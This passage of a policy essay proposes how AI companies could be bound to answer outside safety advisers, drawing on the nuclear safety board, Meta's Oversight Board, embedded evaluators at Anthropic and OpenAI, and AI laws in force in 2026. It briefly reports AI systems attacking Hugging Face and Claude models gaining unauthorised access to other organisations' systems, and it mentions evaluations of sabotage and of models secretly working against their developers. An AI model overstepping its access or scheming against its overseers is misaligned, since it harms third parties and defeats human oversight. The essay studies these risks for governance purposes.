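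The paper also warned that a quorum set too high could bias a board towards doing nothing. The Board's experience has since shown how serious this problem can be. There is a related danger if a board can meet only when the company calls a meeting, because the company could avoid advice in an emergency by not calling one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest corporate parallel to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

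Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which pays for a separate company that contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, so the separation is incomplete. But a committee of existing board members selects new members, and anyone can suggest a candidate. Meta therefore can't easily silence its advisers by leaving seats empty, as a President can with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. They work part-time and were reportedly paid a six-figure salary, a much more serious commitment than Axon's two meetings a year.

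The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which normally has seven days to carry them out. Its recommendations about Meta's general policies are not binding, but Meta has committed to answering them publicly, originally within 30 days and later within 60. By comparison, the Secretary of Energy has 45 days to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, or 90 with an extension.

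The case of Donald Trump's Facebook account involved both a binding ruling and non-binding recommendations. Facebook, as Meta was then called, suspended the account indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and left the company to choose a definite penalty within six months. The board also made 19 policy recommendations. Facebook responded in June, within the 30 days allowed. It set the suspension at two years and promised to carry out 15 of the recommendations fully and one in part. It rejected one and was still considering the other two.

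By the Oversight Board's own count in December 2025, Meta had implemented about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. The board tracks them using Meta's progress reports and other material Meta has published. It usefully separates changes that public evidence confirms from those that Meta only says it has made, which a single percentage doesn't show. The rate is slightly below the National Transportation Safety Board's, which is about 82%, but advisers can raise either figure by recommending easy changes. For example, telling users which rule they broke is far easier for Meta than changing what its software promotes.

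Meta has agreed to be bound by the Oversight Board's rulings, which usually concern one post, but remains free to set its own policies, which can affect billions of people. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later, the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing any assessment of the effects on human rights. As with Axon's drone plan, the company announced a major decision before its advisers could influence it.

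Meta's approach would also need changes before it could cover the release of AI models. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. An answer 60 days after the release would come too late to prevent harm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised reviewers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

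Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some evidence could help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

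Amodei compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious because Anthropic, unlike a bank that can't dismiss its examiners, could end METR's access whenever it liked, though doing so would somewhat damage its reputation.

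The criticism about independence is also partly right. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. But it does not depend on the companies for money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does need access from Anthropic, though, and a reviewer that fears losing access may soften its criticism.

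OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations it chose are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research is to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

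Goodfire's engineers, by contrast, study what happens inside models mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The possibility of a sale would raise doubts about Goodfire's independence, much as financial ties to the Department would raise doubts about a Board member's.

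| Reviewer and company | Access | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

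OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

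The rule on internal-only models may matter most. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can publish results only about released ones. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the public would hear least about the newest and hardest-to-judge models. Apollo Research's work partly makes up for this because it covers internal use.

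OpenAI can also ask reviewers to delay publication. In September it had already set out principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could use as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding that a model is unsafe to release, because waiting a few weeks could mean the report comes out after the model does.

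The reviewers did win one right that resembles the Board's ability to report denied information to Congress. Transluce plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, which it calls essential to the agreement. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but it can't keep the refusal secret. However, nobody outside the company has a duty to follow up, while the Board's reports go to committees that control the Department's budget.

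### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks whether the evidence supports this. For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions.

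In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR used confidential material from the company, some of which it had received for an earlier review of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. For that earlier review, METR says it saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

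METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR said had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own tests, had shown that the model could not do the research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

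METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response, so it wrote a second review of the expected version. It published both reviews and recommended the original review. It had taken a similar approach in March, reviewing two versions of the sabotage report (METR, 2026). This approach avoids the main weakness of the Board's private draft stage, because the public can still find out what mistakes a company corrected after a private warning.

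In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the new estimate on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently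 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

METR had much better access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily have been 1.3 or 3 times. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about six person-months. That is very little for such an important question, which supports Gyges's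 complaint about staffing.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. If faster progress is itself the danger, this is a fair safety argument as well as a commercial one. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

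METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but a reviewer who had seen only the public report could not have known how close to two the company thought the figure was.

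In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's findings may have influenced the decision. However, Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not simply concede METR's point about the July models.

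According to *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), Anthropic said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. Liam Byrne chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, which had asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable because Anthropic objected to public disclosure, and the committee offered to keep the report private.

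The clearest change came from preparing evidence for METR, before METR had reviewed it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company might have found the missing set eventually, but it looked again because it had to hand over evidence.

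### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees can tell a reviewer what a company's documents leave out, which is why the Board's inspectors spend so much time talking to people at the plants. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether staff at AI companies could also tell reviewers what is missing.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

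The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, which are confidential. A company needs to punish people who leak secrets, and someone can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But engineers who read that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR will probably be more careful about what they tell the next reviewer, whether or not he broke a rule. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell reviewers and promising to protect anyone who follows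 them.

The terms it announced five weeks later probably won't reassure many employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, NPR reported. The assessors can ask to speak to more people. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

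Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer, could take his complaint straight to the Board, but under OpenAI's rules, an engineer in his position who was not on the approved list could not raise a serious concern with Apollo Research in confidence. The company may overlook, or prefer not to approve, the people most worth hearing from.

A second rule bars Apollo Research from using information from conversations with employees in what it publishes, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because one employee's account may be wrong or out of date, but it also gives OpenAI some control over embarrassing facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so a long list of refusals would be informative.

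### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI has one body with more than advisory power, the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed.

The committee could partly make up for the reviewers' lack of authority. Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or redactions to it directly. Transluce would then be reporting to people who have authority and can see all the evidence. The Board has no such recipient at the Department, where the Secretary who receives its advice is also responsible for delivering the warheads.

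The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, so they are not outsiders the way the NRC is to a commercial power station. They would also have to be willing to hold back a product the company was eager to sell. Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to respond to Transluce's findings or to tell the public what it did about them.

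## The duties an AI company would have to accept

OpenAI could fill the gap in Transluce's terms by agreeing that its Safety and Security Committee would answer the findings in writing by a set date. OpenAI would keep control of its models because the committee could still decline to act on the findings.

The duty to answer is one of seven parts of the Board's arrangement. A company could copy six of them with ordinary legal documents. It would be much harder to find the seventh, a body like Congress that can change the operator's budget and legal duties.

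| Part of the Board's arrangement | Company equivalent | Document that could create it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Advisers choose the documents, staff and models they need | Contract | Advisory board, in court |
| Publication | Advisers publish their advice, with narrow redactions | Contract | Advisory board, by publishing |
| Reasoned answer | Company accepts or rejects advice by a set date | Contract and published safety framework | Advisory board or a state attorney general |
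| Plan with dates | Each accepted item has a manager and a finishing date | Contract and published safety framework | Advisory board or a state attorney general |
| Progress reports | Company publishes a monthly list of unfinished work | Contract | Advisory board, in court |
| Protected appointments and budget | Members choose their successors, and the company pays years ahead | Trust | Trustees, in court |
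| Someone above the operator | A committee of directors makes the second decision | Charter or bylaws | Shareholders, in court |

A legislature could create all seven duties by statute, but a company could also adopt them on its own through its bylaws, its charter, a contract or a trust. These differ in how easily the company could back out. Directors can usually change the bylaws on their own, while changing the charter also takes a shareholder vote. A contract with a separate advisory organisation lasts until it expires, so it should run for several years and let the company leave early only after a serious breach. A trust can hold money that the company has already given away.

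### The parts a company can copy

The contract should let the advisers decide what information they need. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might delay information or hide the important part in a long document, so advisers also need to question staff directly. California's whistleblower rules would not protect those conversations, because the rules cover only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The contract would have to protect anyone who speaks to the advisers.

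Companies will object that giving advisers access exposes trade secrets and creates a security risk. The risk is real, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without its safeguards. But advisers can test a model on the company's own computers without taking a copy. The Board's staff handle nuclear weapons secrets under security clearances, so the need for secrecy justifies vetting advisers and controlling how they work, but not refusing to have an advisory board.

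California already has a usable rule for publication. When a company redacts a safety document that state law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A contract could adopt that rule and name an independent lawyer to settle disputes within days.

Publication could also make advice less candid, since advisers may soften a warning they expect to see in a newspaper. Congress reached a reasonable compromise by letting the Board's members talk in private as long as they published a summary. A company's advisers could likewise keep their discussions private and publish the recommendation they agreed on.

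A company's response to a recommendation and its plan for carrying it out both have to cover the whole recommendation. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy accepted the Board's item on federal oversight but left most of it out of its plan. For every accepted item, a company should therefore name a manager, set a finishing date, and say in advance what evidence will show that the work is done, which would also keep monthly progress reports short.

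Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and should never be a response to the member's advice. They also prefer indirect funding, and note that Meta pays its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. The board's budget was $20 million a year when they wrote. A single advisory organisation could serve several companies, so that no one client could close it by leaving. New York's law charges large AI developers a share of the cost of the state office that oversees them, and a legislature could fund independent advisers the same way.

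### What the AI laws require in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union all regulate the most advanced AI models, but none requires a company to respond to outside advice.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, shows that the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, stating how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they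 must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The closest thing to a duty to answer applies only to employees. A large developer must let staff who work on these risks report a danger anonymously, and must then give the person who reported it monthly updates on its investigation and the action it has taken. An outside expert who raises the same concern has no right to these updates.

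New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York brought the act closer to California's law before the governor signed the final version in March. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but it has no whistleblower protections. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the oversight office's costs.

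The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, adds outside evaluation in most cases. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market. Independent experts on a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the company does not have to answer them.

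| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine | Duty to answer outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

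Illinois has come closest to imposing such duties. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers there will need a yearly independent audit from 2028. If a developer has not complied with the law, the auditor must explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. The paper describes no duty to accept or reject the recommendations, so developers will have to publish the auditor's advice but not a response to it.

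A company could still use these laws to make its own promise binding. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which must cover its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. If the framework included a duty to answer an advisory board within seven days, a company that ignored the board would break state law, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The same would apply in New York from January. The company could delete the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

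This is the easiest way to give some legal force to a duty to answer, and it needs no new legislation. It also suits a fast-moving industry, because the company writes the details and the state holds it to them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, makes a similar case for transparency laws, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

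This route covers only catastrophic risks, however, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Congress might also override the state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to do this while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. A House bill, sent to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would introduce federal oversight. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it would require independent evaluation. Neither proposal was law in early December.

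A contract would probably survive a federal override of state law, since courts usually distinguish between duties a state imposes and duties a company accepts voluntarily. A company that intends to keep its promise should therefore also put it in a contract.

### Who could take the place of Congress

Congress has often been slow to use its powers over the Department, but it doesn't run the plants and can act without the Secretary's permission. No single body has the same independent power over an AI company.

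The directors come closest in day-to-day power. They can dismiss the chief executive, set budgets and stop a release. But they are also responsible for the company's commercial success, much like the Secretary, who has to both deliver warheads and keep the plants safe. In 2023, Anthropic tried to reduce the commercial pressure on its directors by creating a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can eventually choose most of its directors. But it also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

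Written advice could make directors more careful, because it removes the excuse that they didn't know. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that they had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Directors who read a warning and reject it in good faith are probably safe from such a suit, but never having read it would make their defense much weaker.

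Shareholders can replace directors and sue them, but most bought their shares to make money, and a delayed release may cost them some. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. Shareholders are more useful for keeping an advisory board in existence, because a clause in the charter would let them stop directors from quietly abolishing it.

Unlike directors, regulators are independent of the company. The European Commission is the strongest candidate because it can take a model off the market and fine larger companies more. But it enforces the AI Act, and a company that ignores its advisers may still be complying with that law. State attorneys general have more room to bargain when a company needs something from them. In 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its corporate restructuring, and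 it gave them written commitments, including one that its safety committee could halt a release. Those commitments could also have included a duty to answer outside advisers.

Courts can enforce a contract only if someone brings a case. An advisory board that is a separate legal entity could bring one if it has money for lawyers. Schuett and colleagues mention contractual penalties, but US courts generally won't enforce a sum that is plainly a punishment, and an advisory board loses no money when a company ignores it. The contract should therefore let the advisory board ask a court to order the company to publish an answer. A judge can easily tell whether the company has obeyed such an order without needing to understand AI.

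Large customers have the closest equivalent to Congress's control of the budget. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy from an AI company that is late in answering its advisers. But the customer would need another supplier, and it may want the new model as badly as the company wants to sell it. A government customer could even weaken the advisers' position, because California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

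The best available substitute is probably a directors' committee that would make the second decision quickly, combined with an attorney general who could punish the company if the committee never made one. Only a legislature can change the company's legal duties, and it would have to act on what the advisers publish.

### What the law can do about false promises

Schuett and colleagues mention "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical commitments mainly for public relations. A company could easily use an advisory board this way, by advertising its distinguished members and ignoring what they write. Laws against misleading the public offer some protection.

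US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that would matter to them. Investors who sue over an ordinary public statement generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. But a company can be liable for a false statement in the documents for a public share offering without any proof of intent. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not break the main anti-fraud rule. So a company could probably say nothing about its advisers' objections unless some other rule required disclosure. But it could not tell investors that the advisers had reviewed a model and leave out that they had opposed its release.

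Consumer-protection law covers claims that are likely to mislead customers about something they care about, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Facebook agreed to an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order. The new order also required the company to create an independent privacy committee of directors. The FTC thus turned a false promise into a lasting duty about how the company was run, but only after seven years and a second violation.

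California's AI law itself bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can enforce the ban without identifying an investor or customer who was deceived. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

None of these laws can make a company promise anything or take good advice. A company could also sincerely promise to answer its advisers, then openly withdraw the promise a year later, without having made a false statement. These laws work best against a company that keeps advertising a duty it has stopped performing, so the promise should be precise enough for an outsider to see when the company breaks it. A seven-day deadline is better than "We take our advisers' views seriously" because a missed deadline is easy to prove, while the vaguer statement is almost impossible to disprove.

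### Draft terms

A contract could put these duties into ten terms. All periods are in calendar days unless stated.

1. The company supplies the information, interviews and model access that the advisory board requests within five working days. Only a named executive may refuse, in writing and with reasons. Silence counts as a refusal.
2. Any employee may speak to the advisory board in confidence, and the company may not punish them for it.
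3. The company gives 28 days' notice before it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, or begins using one extensively inside the company.
4. The advisory board sends the company a draft recommendation and allows three days for corrections. It publishes the final text together with the company's answer, or alone if the answer is late. The company may redact only secrets and security details, and must describe what it removed.
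5. The company accepts or rejects each item within seven days. A rejection must respond to the advisory board's evidence and give any risk estimate the company relied on. Silence counts as a rejection.
6. The advisory board has three days to reaffirm, revise or drop a rejected item. If it keeps the item, a committee of directors decides within four days and publishes its reasons.
7. An acceptance names a manager, a finishing date and the evidence that will show the work is done.
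8. Each month the company publishes a list of unfinished work, overdue answers and refused requests.
9. The company does not begin the release or internal use in question until it has published a final answer. The pause ends if the advisory board misses one of its own deadlines, and a second pause requires new evidence.
10. Members choose their successors and serve until replaced. A majority of sitting members can act, with a minimum of two. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, an outside body named in the contract fills it. The company pays the budget two years ahead, and its duties continue while seats are empty.

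The terms should also let the advisory board go straight to the directors if a released model is causing serious harm, and require the directors to answer within 48 hours. The advisory board must be able to call its own emergency meetings. Meta's Oversight Board can normally meet remotely at two days' notice, or with less notice if the emergency is imminent.

### A release delayed for one test

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. The model is good at finding security holes, and customers will use it to test their own networks. The advisory board notices that nobody has checked whether the model stays inside the network it is supposed to test. It advises the company to delay the release until the company has done that check, which takes ten days.

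| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | 0 | Company gives notice and hands over its test results |
| Monday 8 February | 7 | Advisory board sends a private draft |
| Thursday 11 February | 10 | Company's corrections are due |
| Friday 12 February | 11 | Advisory board issues the recommendation, and the pause begins |
| Friday 19 February | 18 | Company's answer is due |
| Monday 22 February | 21 | If the answer is no, advisory board must reaffirm, revise or drop its advice |
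| Friday 26 February | 25 | Directors' decision is due |
| Monday 1 March | 28 | Planned release |

If the company rejects the recommendation and the directors support that decision, the release goes ahead on time. By then, the public will have had ten days to read the recommendation and three to read the directors' reasons.

If the company accepts on 19 February, it can start the test on the 22nd and have results by 4 March. If the advisory board then has three days to read them, the company could release the model on Monday 8 March, a week late. A bad result would be new evidence and could justify a second recommendation. If the advisory board issued one on 7 March and the company rejected it, the directors would have to decide by 21 March, and the model could come out the next day, three weeks late.

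The strongest practical objection to any formal process is that it is too slow. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days apart. If the Secretary initially rejects a recommendation, the time limits in the Board's procedure allow 195 days from the draft recommendation to the Secretary's plan, or 285 with the full extensions for his response and plan. A company that copied this procedure could release a new model before resolving a dispute about the last one. Under the draft terms, the same dispute takes 18 days from the draft recommendation to the directors' decision. A one-week delay is less than 5% of the time between the two Claude releases.

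The 28 days' notice may burden a company more than the pause itself. Companies often keep changing and testing a model until shortly before release, and a rival's launch may tempt them to bring the date forward. The company could therefore give notice of a nearly finished version and send later test results as they arrive. For an urgent security fix, the directors could waive the notice and publish their reason.

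The timetable is also demanding for the advisers, who have one week to read the evidence and write a draft. Experts who meet twice a year could not do this, so the advisers would need permanent staff who already knew the company's tests, much as the Board's inspectors know their plants.

### Whether a pause is still advice

Congress did not let the Board delay the construction of new plants, so a company could reasonably ask whether an advisory board that can delay a release has become a regulator.

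The pause in the draft terms gives the advisers only a small power, which is to make the company give its reasons before the release. Their role is still advisory because the company can end the pause by answering the recommendation, even if it rejects it. If the company rejected the recommendation on the day it arrived, and the advisory board and the directors also acted at once, the pause could end within a day.

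The pause would become a veto if the advisers could prolong it by taking weeks to reaffirm their advice or by sending a new objection each time the company answered the last one. Term 9 prevents both, and a company should not agree to a pause without those limits.

The company could instead go ahead with the release while the answer is pending, as Meta can with its Oversight Board's policy recommendations. That works badly for a model whose weights anyone can download. The case for a pause is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it, though perhaps not before someone has misused it.

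### Three ways the Board's arrangement failed

The draft terms would have helped most with restricted access. When NNSA stopped cooperating with the review of electrical testers at Pantex, it spent at least four months considering whether the Board had jurisdiction. Under term 1, a company's delay would count as a refusal after five working days. The executive who let the deadline pass would be named in the next monthly list, and the advisers could ask a court to order access. They could also recommend delaying the release until they had seen the evidence, and that recommendation would start a pause.

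Advisers can't ask for a document they don't know exists. Anthropic's staff overlooked a set of transcripts in their first search for security incidents, so even an honest company may not know what records it has. Confidential conversations with employees are the best remedy, but they only work if an employee has noticed the problem and trusts the advisers.

The terms do much less to prevent a refusal that comes with reasons. In the tritium case, NNSA answered the Board, explained its reasons and refused again. A company could do the same in two weeks and release its model on time. Term 5 would at least have obliged Lisa Gordon-Hagerty to give any figures behind her claim about the risk to workers. A company could also agree to revisit each refusal after 90 days and publish whether its reasons had held up. Such a review would be useful because circumstances can change, as when the Department's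 promised replacement plant later dropped out of its budget request. But if the directors have read the evidence and still disagree, advisers without authority can only go public or resign.

Vacancies would be harder to exploit than they are at the Board, because the company would not choose new members, two members would be enough to act, and the advisory board's staff would keep their right to information. If most members resigned at once, as they did at Axon, the outside body would have to replace them. If the company released a model in the meantime without advice, it should have to announce that the advisory board had not reviewed it.

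A company could also keep the advisory board fully staffed but stop replying to it. The unanswered advice would go to the directors, and the contract would bar the model's release until they published a decision. If they released it anyway, the advisers could sue and an attorney general could seek a fine, but both would probably come after the release, and a rich company in a hurry might accept the lawsuit and the fine.

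The company could also wait for the contract to expire. To make that harder, the contract should renew automatically unless the company gives a year's public notice and explains why. The advisers would keep their staff and money during that year, and customers, investors and lawmakers would know that the company planned to let the contract end.
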